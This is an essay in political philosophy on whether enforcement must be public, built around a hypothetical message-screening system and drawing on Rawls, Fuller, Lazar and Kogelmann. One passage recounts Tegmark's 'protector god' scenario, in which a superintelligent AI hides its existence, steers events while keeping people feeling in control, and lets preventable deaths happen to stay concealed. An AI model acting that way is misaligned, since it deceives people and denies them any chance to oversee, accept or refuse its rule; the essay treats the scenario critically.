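# Publicity and Unfelt Enforcement: Whether People Must Know How Rules Are Enforced on Them

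## Why known enforcement and unfelt enforcement seem to conflict

In political philosophy, a rule has publicity when people can know the rule, the reasons for it and how the authorities enforce it, and can know that others can know this too. Many accounts of legitimate government require publicity, holding that a government has no right to rule by rules that it hides or enforces by hidden means. Some designers of safety measures want enforcement that stops the rare person who means serious harm and that everyone else never feels. The two aims seem to conflict because people who learn how the enforcement works may start to feel it.

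Suppose a government uses software to screen everyone's messages and purchases for signs of a planned mass killing, and the software alerts a human analyst only when it finds a match. The motive could be a threat like the one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives do-it-yourself biology as an example of a technology that might let anybody with basic training kill millions. A list of known suspects would be little use against that threat, since the next killer may have done nothing to get onto it. A gardener buys fertiliser and messages a friend about it. The software reads both records, finds no match, and nothing further happens. Must the operators tell the gardener that the system exists?

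### The argument

Enforcement machinery is everything that detects, prevents or punishes breaches of a rule, so it takes in the software, the analyst, the police who act on an alert and the court that tries the case. Felt control is a person's experience that someone else is watching, pressing or restricting them, whether or not the experience is accurate. The case for thinking that the operators cannot have everything they want then runs like this:

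1. Enforcement is legitimate only if the people subject to it can know the rules and the enforcement machinery.
2. People who know that someone is monitoring them feel controlled.
3. The design succeeds only if it prevents the harm without anyone feeling controlled.

So no design is both legitimate and successful.

The reason for premise (3) is that people who think they may be watched sometimes give up lawful conduct, which lawyers call a chilling effect. For example, a system that frightens a medical student out of looking up toxins itself causes some harm.

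The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Premise (1) requires only that people *can* know, while premise (2) is about people who *do* know. A statute in a public register that nobody opens would satisfy the first without triggering the second. In practice, the word "anyone" in premise (3) closes this gap. Suppose that in a country of 50 million, one person in a hundred reads about the system and one in ten of those readers feels watched. Then 50,000 people feel controlled, and under the strict wording one is enough for failure. If the wording were relaxed to "hardly anyone", the argument would depend on how many people know and how many of them mind. The conclusion also covers only designs that monitor people, so it does not apply when a supplier enforces a rule by ceasing to sell a dangerous pathogen, which requires no monitoring of customers.

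There are four ways out:

- Weaken premise (1). Perhaps people must be able to know the rule and the fact that someone enforces it, but not every part of the machinery.
- Deny premise (2). Perhaps many people can know about monitoring and feel nothing in particular.
- Give up premise (3). Felt control then becomes a cost to keep low and to weigh against lives, and its presence no longer proves that the design has failed.
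- Conceal the system. People who have never heard of it cannot feel controlled because they know about it. The operators must then either accept the charge of illegitimacy and defend the system anyway, or dispute the charge.

Operators who accept the charge can draw a respectable argument from the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he allows that a good enough end could make even authoritarian means permissible all things considered. But he adds that a wrong remains even when the end outweighs it, and that the means can be excused only if no less objectionable ones would achieve something comparably valuable. Operators who dispute the charge can turn to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret (Stanford Encyclopedia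 of Philosophy, *Publicity*, 2005).

Concealing enforcement does not guarantee that people won't feel controlled, either. That feeling need not be accurate, so a rumour can produce it as well as a published statute can, but the rumour leaves out the limits that a statute would specify.

### Legitimacy, justice and popularity

A power is legitimate, in the sense premise (1) requires, when its holders have a right to it and use it in the right way. Lazar distinguishes what a power is for, how its holders use it and who they are, and applies "legitimacy" only to how they use it; the sense here also covers who they are. Legitimacy differs from justice, but philosophers disagree about how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) compares two views. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if its social order protects all citizens from domination (subjection to a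 power that could interfere at its own discretion, even if it never does), and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can therefore be either one without the other. For John Rawls, legitimacy is the weaker requirement, since all just institutions are legitimate but unjust ones can be too.

Suppose five officials set up the screening system on their own initiative, without legal authority, and it treats everyone alike, never raises a false alarm and stops three massacres. Pettit could call the resulting order just but the way the officials imposed it illegitimate. Rawls would have to say that if the order is illegitimate, it is not fully just either. Neither would accept that preventing the massacres settles whether the system is legitimate.

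Premise (1) is a claim about what is right, which is also different from a claim about what people will accept. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for people's belief that a power is rightful, and some writers on AI still do. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues in this vein that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because people who cannot follow the reasons for a decision consider even an accurate one arbitrary. But people hold no beliefs about a system they have never heard of, so a secret system cannot cause such a crisis until they learn it exists. Premise (1) would apply from the system's first day of operation, even if it stayed secret for a century.

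Lazar defends the publicity requirement with two cases. In the first, a state uses its power for good ends, but its citizens cannot possibly find out whether it keeps to proper limits or has any right to act. Lazar argues that such a state could hardly be legitimate. Citizens cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot tell whether the officials are keeping them, and authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting to an act without knowing what it is. The second case concerns authority. A town deputises 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and nobody keeps a record of who was picked. The next day, a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up litter that someone else dropped, but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the stranger authority and failed.

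The example of the constables applies more directly to an officer who knocks on a door after an alert than to the scanning software. The officer claims authority face to face, as a constable does, but the software gives nobody an order. A sceptic could therefore accept the point about the officer and still ask why the scanning has to be public. The argument from accountability gives a stronger reason here, since nobody can challenge a search that they have no way of discovering. Lazar also requires less than the most literal reading of premise (1). A reasonably competent citizen must be able to establish that the power is legitimate, but need not understand every detail of the system or receive an explanation of each decision.

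Publicity requires more than that each person can find out how rules are enforced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general knowledge, where each person knows or is able to know, from mutual knowledge, where each also knows that the others know. Suppose every citizen had read a leaked memo about the screening system but thought nobody else had. They would all know about the system, but none would expect support for raising it at a public meeting. Rawls's publicity condition, which comes in levels, requires mutual knowledge.

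### What "unfelt" can mean

Three countries could run identical screening software, and in each of them the gardener could feel nothing at all.

In one case, parliament debates, passes and publishes a screening act, and the newspapers explain what it does. Afterwards, messages arrive as quickly as before, no warning appears on anyone's screen, and most people stop thinking about the act. The monitoring is unnoticed in the sense that people know it exists but do not notice it while it works.

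Another case is undisclosed monitoring, in which a minister signs a secret order and no published law mentions the software. Officials have not lied about it, because nobody has asked.

In the remaining country, a journalist does ask whether the government reads everyone's messages, and the minister says it does not. This is denied monitoring, and it leaves the journalist with a false belief and a reason to stop looking.

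Real governments have an option between silence and denial. Under American freedom-of-information law, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which is called a Glomar response. The agency avoids disclosure without lying, although a persistent journalist may take the refusal as a hint.

Arguments about such systems go wrong because "unfelt" describes all three countries. Premise (1) rules out the undisclosed and denied versions because the people subject to them cannot know how the rules are enforced. The unnoticed version satisfies premise (1), but whether it also satisfies premise (3) depends entirely on premise (2), that is, on whether people who know about the act feel watched on an ordinary day when nothing reminds them of it. A designer who promises that nobody will feel the system, without saying which version is on offer, may be using the published act's good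 reputation to defend a system that works only as long as nobody finds out about it.

### Rousseau's pupil and Tegmark's protector god

People wanted to govern others without their feeling it long before software existed. In Book II of *Émile* (1762), his treatise on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau advises a tutor on how to manage a young boy without giving him orders: "let him always think he is master while you are really master". The tutor controls the boy's work, play, pleasures and pains, so that the boy does only what he wants, but the tutor determines what that is. Rousseau expects that a boy who meets no open opposition would have no reason to lie and would stop looking for faults in the person in charge of him. The boy would also show himself as he is, which would let the tutor study him at leisure.

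Rousseau illustrates the method with another child, a spoiled boy in his temporary care who threatened to go out walking alone. Rousseau obtained the father's consent, arranged the whole scene beforehand, and let him go. Neighbours wondered aloud where the little gentleman could be going, and some urchins teased him. A friend of Rousseau's whom the boy had never met followed him, then struck up a conversation and brought him home ashamed. Rousseau would not take the boy out for the rest of that day, for fear that he would discover the scheme. The monitoring was at first only undisclosed, but hiding it took an actor and a staged street, and by the end it was little different from an outright lie.

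Rousseau did not think such a pupil was free. "There is no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of liberty," he wrote, because it captures the will itself. He was recommending this to someone in charge of a child. Applied to citizens, it becomes a warning, since it implies that not feeling controlled is no evidence of being free from control, and may even be a sign of how thorough the control is. Rousseau took a different view of governing adults in *The Social Contract*, published the same year, where legitimate authority depends on the democratic justification of the laws.

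In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) puts a machine in the tutor's position. Chapter 5 describes possible futures after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the "protector god" future, a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI promotes human happiness only through interventions that preserve people's "feeling of being in control of our own destiny", and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that such an AI might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke if it had existed in the 1930s, and that it could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that looks like luck. The same chapter also describes a "benevolent dictator" future, in which the AI rules openly. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes this future as one where everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most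 people think this is a good thing.

To stay hidden, the protector god has to allow some preventable suffering and death, because a world with too few disasters would reveal its existence. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park know of coming submarine attacks on Allied convoys but act on only a fraction of them, so that the Germans will not guess that their cipher is broken. Operators of an undisclosed screening system would face the same choice. If the police turn up before every planned massacre, someone will ask how they knew. The operators can let some of the plots go ahead, or they can invent an informant to explain each arrest and so start lying about the system. Premise (3) requires that the design prevent the harm and that nobody feel controlled, but under concealment, achieving either one partly undermines the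 other.

Tegmark lists two further drawbacks: some religious people may disapprove, and humans have to live with much less advanced technology than the AI has discovered. He does not list the complaint behind premise (1), that people living under the protector god never get the chance to accept or refuse it.

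## What Rawls's publicity condition asks of enforcement

Rawls's publicity condition is mainly about principles of justice and is part of his description of an ideal society. It therefore supports premise (1), the claim that enforcement is legitimate only if people can know the rules and the mechanisms that enforce them, less directly than it seems to. Applying the condition to a screening program takes further argument, and showing that a government that falls short of it is illegitimate takes even more.

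Rawls's ideal is a "well-ordered society", in which all citizens accept the same principles of justice and know that the others accept them too. The society's main political, legal and economic institutions, which Rawls together calls the "basic structure", satisfy those principles. Rawls selects the principles through a thought experiment called the original position, in which parties choose on behalf of citizens without knowing whether those citizens are rich or poor, talented or untalented, religious or not. He argues that the parties would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair opportunity and limits on inequality. He calls the resulting theory "justice as fairness".

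### The three levels

According to Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, a well-ordered society may achieve three levels of publicity:

1. Citizens mutually recognise the principles of justice, and they publicly know, or reasonably believe, that the institutions of the basic structure actually satisfy them.
2. Citizens mutually recognise the general facts on which the parties in the original position relied when they selected those principles.
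3. Citizens mutually recognise the complete justification of justice as fairness in its own terms.

A society that achieves all three levels of publicity satisfies the full publicity condition. Rawls's earlier *Political Liberalism* (1993) also has a section on these levels, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes its requirement that the institutions be just and that "everyone recognizes this". The whole justification has to be available in the public culture for anyone who wants to consider it, but Rawls does not expect every citizen to work through it. In a footnote, he admits to the fantasy that books like his own are known in that culture.

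Suppose one of the country's principles protects private correspondence and allows intrusions only where they protect people's liberty overall. If parliament has published a screening act, citizens can compare it with the principle and argue about whether it fits. But if a minister has signed a secret order instead, citizens may know the principle well and still be unable to tell whether their institutions satisfy it, because they don't know that the institution most likely to violate it exists.

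The general facts are harder to apply, because Rawls means facts broad enough to guide a choice of principles and limits them to common sense and uncontroversial science. The case for screening depends on the narrower claims that a single person could kill thousands with cheap materials, that watching known suspects would miss that person, and that software can find the plot in time. If the evidence for these claims is classified, citizens can read the act but cannot judge whether they need it.

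The full justification would connect the principle to the facts and show why the intrusion is compatible with equal liberty. The gardener need never read it, but it must be publicly available, for example as a report in a public library. A classified memorandum would not be enough, however good its reasoning. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, describes a conscript, Anthony, who searches diligently for a moral justification of the war he must fight and finds none. The war is just, but only the country's top politicians and diplomats know the reasons. Anthony is worse off than someone who has heard the argument and rejected it, because he has nothing from which to build an argument.

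The words "or reasonably believe" allow the first item on the list to be met even when enforcement is secret. Someone in the country with the secret order could examine everything in public view, reasonably conclude that the institutions are just, and even be right, if the screening is also just. Whether meeting Rawls's wording in this way is enough depends on why he wanted publicity.

### False consciousness and civic education

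Rawls hoped that a fully public society would be free of ideology in Marx's sense of false consciousness, which he divides into illusion and delusion. People under an illusion see the surface of an arrangement and think that is all there is to it. Marx thought this happened when people looked at a capitalist market and missed the exploitation beneath. Delusions are false beliefs or inhuman values that people hold because they psychologically need them to play their part in society, and because its institutions would not work properly without them.

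Undisclosed screening produces something close to an illusion. The gardener sees that messages arrive promptly, knows that the constitution protects correspondence, and concludes that nobody is reading them. Denied screening produces something closer to a delusion, since officials encourage a false belief that the system depends on. The comparison is inexact because the gardener has no psychological need for the belief and would drop it on hearing the truth. But Rawls hoped publicity would remove the kind of belief that is reasonable only because somebody hid the evidence, so the lenient reading of "reasonably believe" defeats the purpose of publicity.

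Rawls does not think publicity guarantees success here. He relies on freedom of thought and liberty of conscience, because inquiry tends over time to expose illusions, if anything does. This is a problem for the published act too, because any chilling effect weakens the inquiry he relies on.

Publicity also has an educational role. Rawls supposes that people who grow up in a well-ordered society form their idea of themselves as citizens largely from its public culture. A child who learns about the screening act at school might conclude that citizens accept a small shared burden to protect one another, or that the state regards each of them as a possible murderer. The child would draw neither lesson while the system stayed secret, and defenders of secrecy could count this as an advantage. Rawls offers the educational effect as common-sense sociology and cites no studies of it, so his account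 doesn't help predict which lesson the child would draw.

Rawls does give a reason for not letting secrecy decide the matter. The parties in the original position must evaluate principles by the political, social and psychological consequences of everyone knowing them. If officials judged a screening system the same way, they would have to assess it as if the whole country knew about it, and count any resulting felt control against it. They could not find that the public would hate the system and then justify it by keeping it secret. But they would not have to reject it just because one person in a thousand felt watched. This approach treats felt control as a drawback to be weighed, as does the response to the original argument that gives up premise (3).

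### Why penalties have to be public

Read literally, the three levels cover principles, facts and justifications, not police methods. Rawls (1999) comes closer to enforcement in a section of *A Theory of Justice* on the rule of law. He treats a legal system as a set of public rules addressed to rational people, so that they can organise their conduct and rely on one another. From this he concludes that lawmakers must publish laws and define them clearly (which the legal theorist Lon Fuller also required), that they must not punish people retroactively, and that courts must hold fair and open trials. On this view, a tyrant who changed the laws without notice and enjoyed watching people work out the new ones from the penalties would not have a legal system.

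Rawls then explains why a well-ordered society would need penalties. Its citizens share a sense of justice and want to do their part, but each may suspect that some of the others are cheating and be tempted to do the same. He finds it hard to imagine a successful voluntary income tax even under reasonably ideal conditions. A public system of penalties removes the grounds for thinking that others are cheating. Rawls calls effective penal machinery "men's security to one another", and says that the government may never need to use it.

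This argument applies directly to the means of enforcement, because a penalty that nobody has heard of cannot reassure anyone. Principles of justice differ in this respect, since they can bind people who have never thought about them.

### The assurance argument in numbers

Suppose that everyone in a country must either pay the full income tax or cheat. Complying is worth 4 to a person if the others comply, since public services work and the person has acted fairly, and 0 if they do not. Cheating is worth 3 if the others comply and 2 if they do not. If *p* is the probability, in this person's eyes, that the others comply, then:

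- complying is worth 4*p* on average;
- cheating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*.

Complying is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. Someone who estimates *p* at 0.5 expects 2 from complying and 2.5 from cheating, and so cheats. If the government publishes its system of tax inspections and the same person's estimate rises to 0.8, complying is worth 3.2 and cheating 2.8. The change in belief is enough to make complying the better choice even though the example leaves out the fine, which would further lower the value of cheating for anyone who expected the inspectors to catch them.

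Secret inspections cannot raise the estimate directly. They may recover a lot of money, but someone who has never heard of them still puts the chance at 0.5 and still cheats. The government then has to catch and punish people who would have stayed honest if it had announced the inspections.

The argument works only because complying is already the best choice when others comply. If cheating were worth 5 instead of 3 when others complied, people would do better by cheating whatever they believed, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Weithman (2010), in *Why Political Liberalism?*, reads Rawls as wanting to avert a prisoner's dilemma across the whole society without a "Hobbesian sovereign", a ruler who changes what people gain from cheating. Just institutions would instead shape people's characters so that they cared little about gains from free-riding. In the example, a just upbringing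 lowers the 5 to 3, and published enforcement then raises the 0.5 to 0.8. Rawls can therefore count on citizens' sense of justice and still say that a coercive sovereign is presumably always necessary.

A good reply in defense of secrecy is that people may infer compliance from what they see. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of littering, anyone can tell from the state of the streets whether people generally do their duty, without watching any particular person. If secret enforcement kept the streets clean, it would indirectly raise people's estimates of compliance.

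But this could take a while. Suppose someone's estimate is the proportion of honest people among those they have observed, and 10 of the 20 people they have observed were honest. They would have to see 11 more honest people in a row before complying became worthwhile, and 30 in a row before the estimate reached 0.8. People also can't see their neighbours' tax returns, so they may have nothing to observe. And if everyone starts at 0.5, everyone cheats, so anything people do observe will lower their estimates. Secret enforcement avoids this problem only if it stops the cheating by itself, for instance by quietly correcting every false return.

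The assurance argument depends on what people believe about enforcement, and a convincing lie could produce the same belief. A government that announced a thousand tax inspectors and hired none would raise the estimate to 0.8 for as long as nobody found out. Dummy cameras work the same way. To rule out such deception, the argument needs another part of the publicity condition, the requirement that citizens know, or reasonably believe, that their institutions *actually* satisfy the principles of justice.

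### Does anyone need assurance about mass killing?

The assurance argument probably does not support publishing the screening system. It applies to people like the taxpayer, who will comply if assured that others will too. The gardener refrains from mass murder whether or not the neighbours do, and someone planning a massacre will not give it up on learning that everyone else is peaceful.

The argument fits people who are only indirectly connected to the crime much better. Suppose the law requires fertiliser dealers to report suspiciously large orders. A dealer who reports loses customers to any rival who doesn't, so each may be willing to report only if the others do, and published inspections could give them the confidence to start. Rawls's own example of an emergency is similar. Members of rival religious sects are collecting weapons and forming armed bands, and the government considers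 banning possession of firearms. A family that bought a gun because it feared the family across the road might well give it up if it were sure the other family had to do the same.

Citizens may also want assurance about the operators. People will be more willing to report a worrying message from a cousin if they think the analysts investigate only mass killing and do not pass on evidence of unpaid taxes. Publishing the penalties for analysts who exceed their powers would help reassure them. The assurance argument therefore supports publishing the limits on the screening system's operators and the duties of third parties more strongly than it supports publishing how the software finds killers.

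### How much detail

Rawls writes that, whatever form the coercive machinery takes, it is "obviously essential to define precisely the tendency of its operations". He reasons that if citizens know what the machinery penalises, and know that they can avoid doing those things, they can plan accordingly. Anyone who complies with the announced rules then need never fear for their liberty. "Tendency" is a fairly general word, so a driver needs to know the speed limit and the fine, but not where the patrol car will be on a given day.

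The passage could be read strictly, as requiring only that people know what the machinery penalises. The government would then publish the law against mass killing, the sentence and the trial procedure, but keep the screening secret, since the gardener's plans do not depend on it.

Rawls's promise to the law-abiding does not hold for a system that examines everyone and sometimes makes mistakes. If the software wrongly flags one person in 100,000 each year in a country of 50 million, analysts will read the messages of 500 innocent people a year, and police may visit some of them. These people could not have avoided being flagged by reading the statute more carefully. Rawls also requires the people who set up sanctions to weigh the agency's running costs and the danger of wrongly interfering with someone's freedom against the liberty that would be lost without sanctions. They cannot do this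 without estimating the number of false alerts, and citizens cannot check the result unless the estimate is public.

So the published account should tell people that the system exists, whose records it reads, which offence it looks for, what law authorises it, and what happens after a match. It should also state how often the system is wrong, how officials may use anything else they find, and how a wrongly flagged person can complain. It can leave out the exact phrases and thresholds that trigger an alert, the details of live investigations, and probably most of the code. Knowing these things would change a killer's plans but not those of law-abiding people. In a borderline case, the gardener might reasonably want to know that buying ammonium nitrate can contribute to a match, but the account need only give the category of purchase, not the quantity that triggers the alert.

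Rawls allows breaches of the rule of law when they prevent a greater loss of liberty. In his example of armed sects, the government may convict people because weapons were found in their house, unless they can show that somebody else put them there. Some of those convicted will be innocent, but Rawls says citizens may affirm the law as the lesser of two evils. They can affirm it only because they know about it. The example therefore supports harsh laws in an emergency, but using it to defend secret laws would require a further argument.

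Some philosophers think that even this much definition is too much to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by G. A. Cohen, who notes that people in wartime Britain felt obliged to "do their bit" though nobody could have stated how much sacrifice that was. On this view, good-faith efforts can be enough for justice. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of public rules might concede the point where the rules' burdens are far smaller than their benefits. An advocate of secret screening may see support in this concession, since being scanned barely burdens the gardener and may save thousands of lives. But the people in Cohen's example lacked only a precise standard. They all knew that there was a war effort and that others expected them to contribute. The burden of screening is also not small for the 500 people whom the software wrongly flags.

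### From a well-ordered society to a legitimate one

No actual country is well-ordered in Rawls's sense, so if every breach of the publicity condition made a government illegitimate, no government would be legitimate. Rawls judges legitimacy by a separate principle, the liberal principle of legitimacy. It holds that political power is proper only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. The grounds for endorsing them must be principles and ideals that people can accept using their shared reason.

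This principle concerns what people can reasonably be expected to endorse, which may differ from what they have endorsed or even heard of, and it does not mention publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes standards of this kind as normative, meaning that they appeal to what people have reason to believe and value, whatever they actually believe. Philosophers sometimes speak of hypothetical consent as a proxy for this kind of rational justification. A minister could therefore argue that the secret order is legitimate because every reasonable citizen would endorse it after hearing the reasons, even though nobody can tell them those reasons.

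Deriving premise (1) from the liberal principle requires a premise about what citizens could endorse. The most promising candidate comes from Lazar's argument from accountability. It is that citizens could not reasonably be expected to endorse a constitution that lets officials set up coercive systems in secret whenever they like. This seems right. It implies that the five officials who set up the screening system on their own initiative acted wrongly, as does a minister who signs the order without a published power to do so.

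The liberal principle does not establish the whole of premise (1). Citizens might endorse a constitution that allows some secret methods, provided that a public law states the conditions and an independent court enforces them. The principle therefore supports publicity about who may use secret methods, for what purposes and within what limits. To show that it also requires publicity about every program, one would have to show that no reasonable citizen could accept such a constitution, which is much harder.

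Brinkmann reconstructs a different argument. Rawls holds that legitimate constitutional essentials are supported by public reasons, which are reasons everyone can reasonably accept. It is also common knowledge that these reasons are public, so everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. If reasonable people also accept the liberal principle, it seems to follow that everyone knows the essentials are legitimate whenever they are. An arrangement would then not be legitimate if nobody could discover that it was.

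Brinkmann thinks this conclusion is false, because injustice can make an institution illegitimate and ordinary observers cannot detect some injustices. He describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a classist and racist elite college. Tutors give Smith harsher criticism and less support than other students, classmates are cruel, and Smith eventually drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter. Everyone, perhaps including Smith, concludes that Smith lacked the ability. If prejudice can hide an injustice this thoroughly from people of normal intelligence, they may also be unable to tell whether the institution committing it is legitimate.

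The example weakens premise (1) but doesn't refute it. Premise (1) requires that people be able to know the rules and the machinery, and the dean could find out any fact about how the college runs. He just draws the wrong conclusion from those facts. So a defender of publicity can accept Brinkmann's argument and still object to secret orders, but can no longer say that enforcement must be public because legitimacy is always knowable. The argument is a bigger problem for Lazar's requirement that a reasonably competent citizen be able to establish that a power is legitimate, since on Brinkmann's view some legitimate powers would not meet it.

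### Kogelmann's objections

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann criticises Rawls's condition part by part in the book *Secret Government*. The chapter *Seeing Justice Done* (2021) concerns the requirement that citizens see that their institutions are just. Kogelmann finds compelling arguments for this requirement, but argues that there are many ways to understand what it means to see that a distribution of goods is just, and that all of them have serious drawbacks. A society that insists on seeing justice done must therefore, on Kogelmann's view, give up other things of value.

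A Rawlsian can accept that publicity has drawbacks and argue that it is still worth requiring. Rawls himself accepts one when he judges distributions by income, wealth and other things that people can observe, because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for a public standard. The drawbacks may be smaller for enforcement, since courts and inspectors can publish alerts, errors, convictions and successful complaints without working out who deserves what. But there are still some. To show that the screening system treats minorities fairly, the operators might have to record the religion of everyone it flags, and many people would rather the police kept no such list.

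In another chapter, *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), Kogelmann questions the requirement that citizens know that their fellow citizens accept the same theory of justice. He sees social unity as the main reason for the requirement, but argues that such knowledge is very hard to generate. He proposes some mechanisms for producing it and calls them deeply imperfect. Thrasher and Vallier raise a related worry in *The Fragility of Consensus*. They read Rawls's later account of stability as an attempt to solve a mutual assurance problem, mainly through public reason (arguing about politics only from reasons that all can share). They think this attempt fails because it depends on a consensus that is unrealistic in modern democracies and easily broken.

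Published enforcement offers Rawlsians a partial answer. The taxpayer in the example needed to believe that others would pay, and did not need to know their views about justice. Inspections can support that belief among people who have never discussed political philosophy. But as more of the assurance comes from inspectors, less of it comes from citizens' sense of justice. Published enforcement therefore protects compliance better than it protects Rawls's ideal of a society that its members keep stable by their own free activity.

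Kogelmann's *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021) examines the full publicity condition, which requires that citizens of a just society have access, in some sense, to everything the philosopher says about it. Kogelmann argues that this requirement has many interpretations, and that insisting on it would change how people must do political philosophy but would also help achieve worthwhile ends. He also argues that some supposedly fatal criticisms of Rawls depend on interpretations that one can reasonably reject. Rawlsians can therefore still defend the modest reading in Rawls's own text, which requires only that the justification be available. For the screening system, that means publishing a case for the program that a patient outsider could follow, without requiring the gardener to show that they understand it.

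The most damaging objection comes from an earlier article, Kogelmann's *Justice, Diversity, and the Well-Ordered Society* (2017). Kogelmann argues that reasonable people disagree about justice itself, that Rawls eventually admitted this was inevitable in liberal societies, and that a well-ordered society as Rawls defined it is therefore impossible. If so, the publicity condition applies to a society that could not exist. In his later work, Rawls partly retreated in response to this disagreement. Weithman notes that in *Political Liberalism*, Rawls expects citizens to agree on a family of liberal conceptions of justice, of which justice as fairness is only one.

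That is enough agreement for a law against mass killing, which people accept whatever their theory of justice. It may not be enough for the screening system, because two members of the family can differ on how much privacy to give up for how much safety. A government that publishes its reasons should expect some reasonable citizens to understand them and still object.

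## Whether rules must be public when obedience does not depend on knowing them

The taxpayer in Rawls's assurance argument already knows the tax law and only needs to know whether other people will obey it. A simpler reason for publishing rules is that people cannot follow a rule they have never heard of. This guidance argument works well for rules that depend on obedience, but it gives no reason to publish enforcement that makes a rule impossible to break, since that enforcement works even if nobody knows about it.

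### King Rex's secret code

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex repeals the old law and decides each case as it comes, but nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code. Because he doubts his drafting, he announces that he will judge cases by the code but keep its contents a state secret. His subjects tell him they resent being judged by rules they cannot know. His later attempts are retroactive, unintelligible, contradictory, impossible to obey or constantly changing. When he finally produces a decent code, he ignores it in his judgments.

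Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explains that each failure corresponds to a feature that laws must have. The secret code lacks promulgation, the act of making rules known to the people they apply to. Fuller held that a total failure in any one of the eight ways leaves a country with no legal system, and that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a secret rule.

The argument behind the promulgation requirement is short:

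1. Law directs people by giving them rules to follow.
2. People can follow a rule only if they can know it.
3. So lawmakers must make their rules knowable.

Bailey (2013), in *The Promulgation of Law*, defends the second step by pointing out that people must know what a rule is to obey it. Someone who happens to drive at 30 on a street with a secret limit of 30 has not obeyed the limit. The argument doesn't require everyone to read the statute book. Fuller thought publication was justified even if only one person in a hundred looked up the laws of their trade, because that person is entitled to find them and the government cannot tell in advance who it will be.

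The guidance argument supports publishing rules much more strongly than it supports publishing enforcement methods, since the gardener can obey the law against mass killing without knowing about the screening. The economist Friedrich Hayek went further, saying in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) that people should be able to foresee "with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers" and plan their lives accordingly. A police visit after a match is clearly a use of coercive power, but it is less clear that the scan is, since it doesn't make the gardener do anything.

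Kogelmann requires less than either of them. In another chapter of *Secret Government*, *Publicity and the Rule of Law* (2021), he argues that officials may hold people accountable for breaking a law only if those people were aware that it regulated their conduct. He rejects both the view that people must know the law and the view that they must be able to look it up. Anyone the police arrest for planning a massacre knew that massacres were illegal, so secret screening meets his condition. A system that stopped massacres and punished nobody would also meet it, because it would hold nobody accountable.

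The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill argues in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (abstract on beSpacific) that the American constitutional norm against secret law is stronger than the norm against secret fact. The screening software's code is a fact, but the minister's order that sets up the screening is more like a law, since it gives officials a power they would otherwise lack. The guidance argument still cannot explain why the order should be public, because the order guides only the officials, who have read it.

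### "Grim necessity"

Fuller accepted that a government must sometimes keep even a law secret. His example, quoted in *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (Benjamin, 2017), is a legislature that votes money for research into a new weapon. He thought it always unfortunate to conceal an act of government from public criticism, but wrote that at times "we must bow to grim necessity". Still, he could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime or changed the requirements for a valid will.

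The limit makes sense if the main purpose of publicity is guidance. People need to know what is a crime and how to write a will, but few need to know the weapons budget to plan their lives. By that test, the secret screening order is like the weapons budget, because it creates no crime and gives the gardener no new duty.

Benjamin reads Fuller as allowing secrecy only for a limited time and in exceptional circumstances, and suggests that Fuller may have been thinking of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, which the government announced as soon as it had used one. The weapon project was likely to end, but the danger that somebody could brew a lethal pathogen at home has no end date, so an order justified by that danger could stay secret for good. Benjamin notes that Fuller seems not to have considered a permanent emergency, although he was writing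 at the height of the Cold War.

Fuller's regret about the hidden budget also shows that he had reasons for publicity besides guidance. The budget guides no citizen, but he still minds that the public cannot criticise it. In the same chapter, he says that if people cannot obtain the laws, nothing checks officials who disregard them. *Secret Law* (2018) objects to secrecy on similar grounds, because secrecy puts the rules that empower and constrain the government beyond public scrutiny and democratic deliberation. Once enforcement no longer depends on obedience, the case for publicity has to rest mainly on these reasons.

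### Rules that nobody can break

At the end of Fuller's story, Rex dies and his successor, Rex II, transfers government from the lawyers to psychiatrists and public relations experts, who he says can make people happy without rules. Fuller seems to have meant this as a grim joke, but some ordinary devices do get conformity from people who haven't been told any rules.

A locked door keeps out people who don't know they are forbidden to enter. A car with a speed limiter cannot exceed the limit, whatever the driver knows about traffic law. A payment system can refuse an order for a dangerous chemical and show the same message it shows when the network is down. All three work on people who don't know the rule, but they differ in what those people can learn from being stopped. Someone who tries the door finds that it is locked and can ask who has the key. A driver who reaches the limit notices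 that the accelerator has stopped responding and can look up why, though someone who drives slowly may never notice the limiter. The buyer probably blames the bank and learns nothing about the rule.

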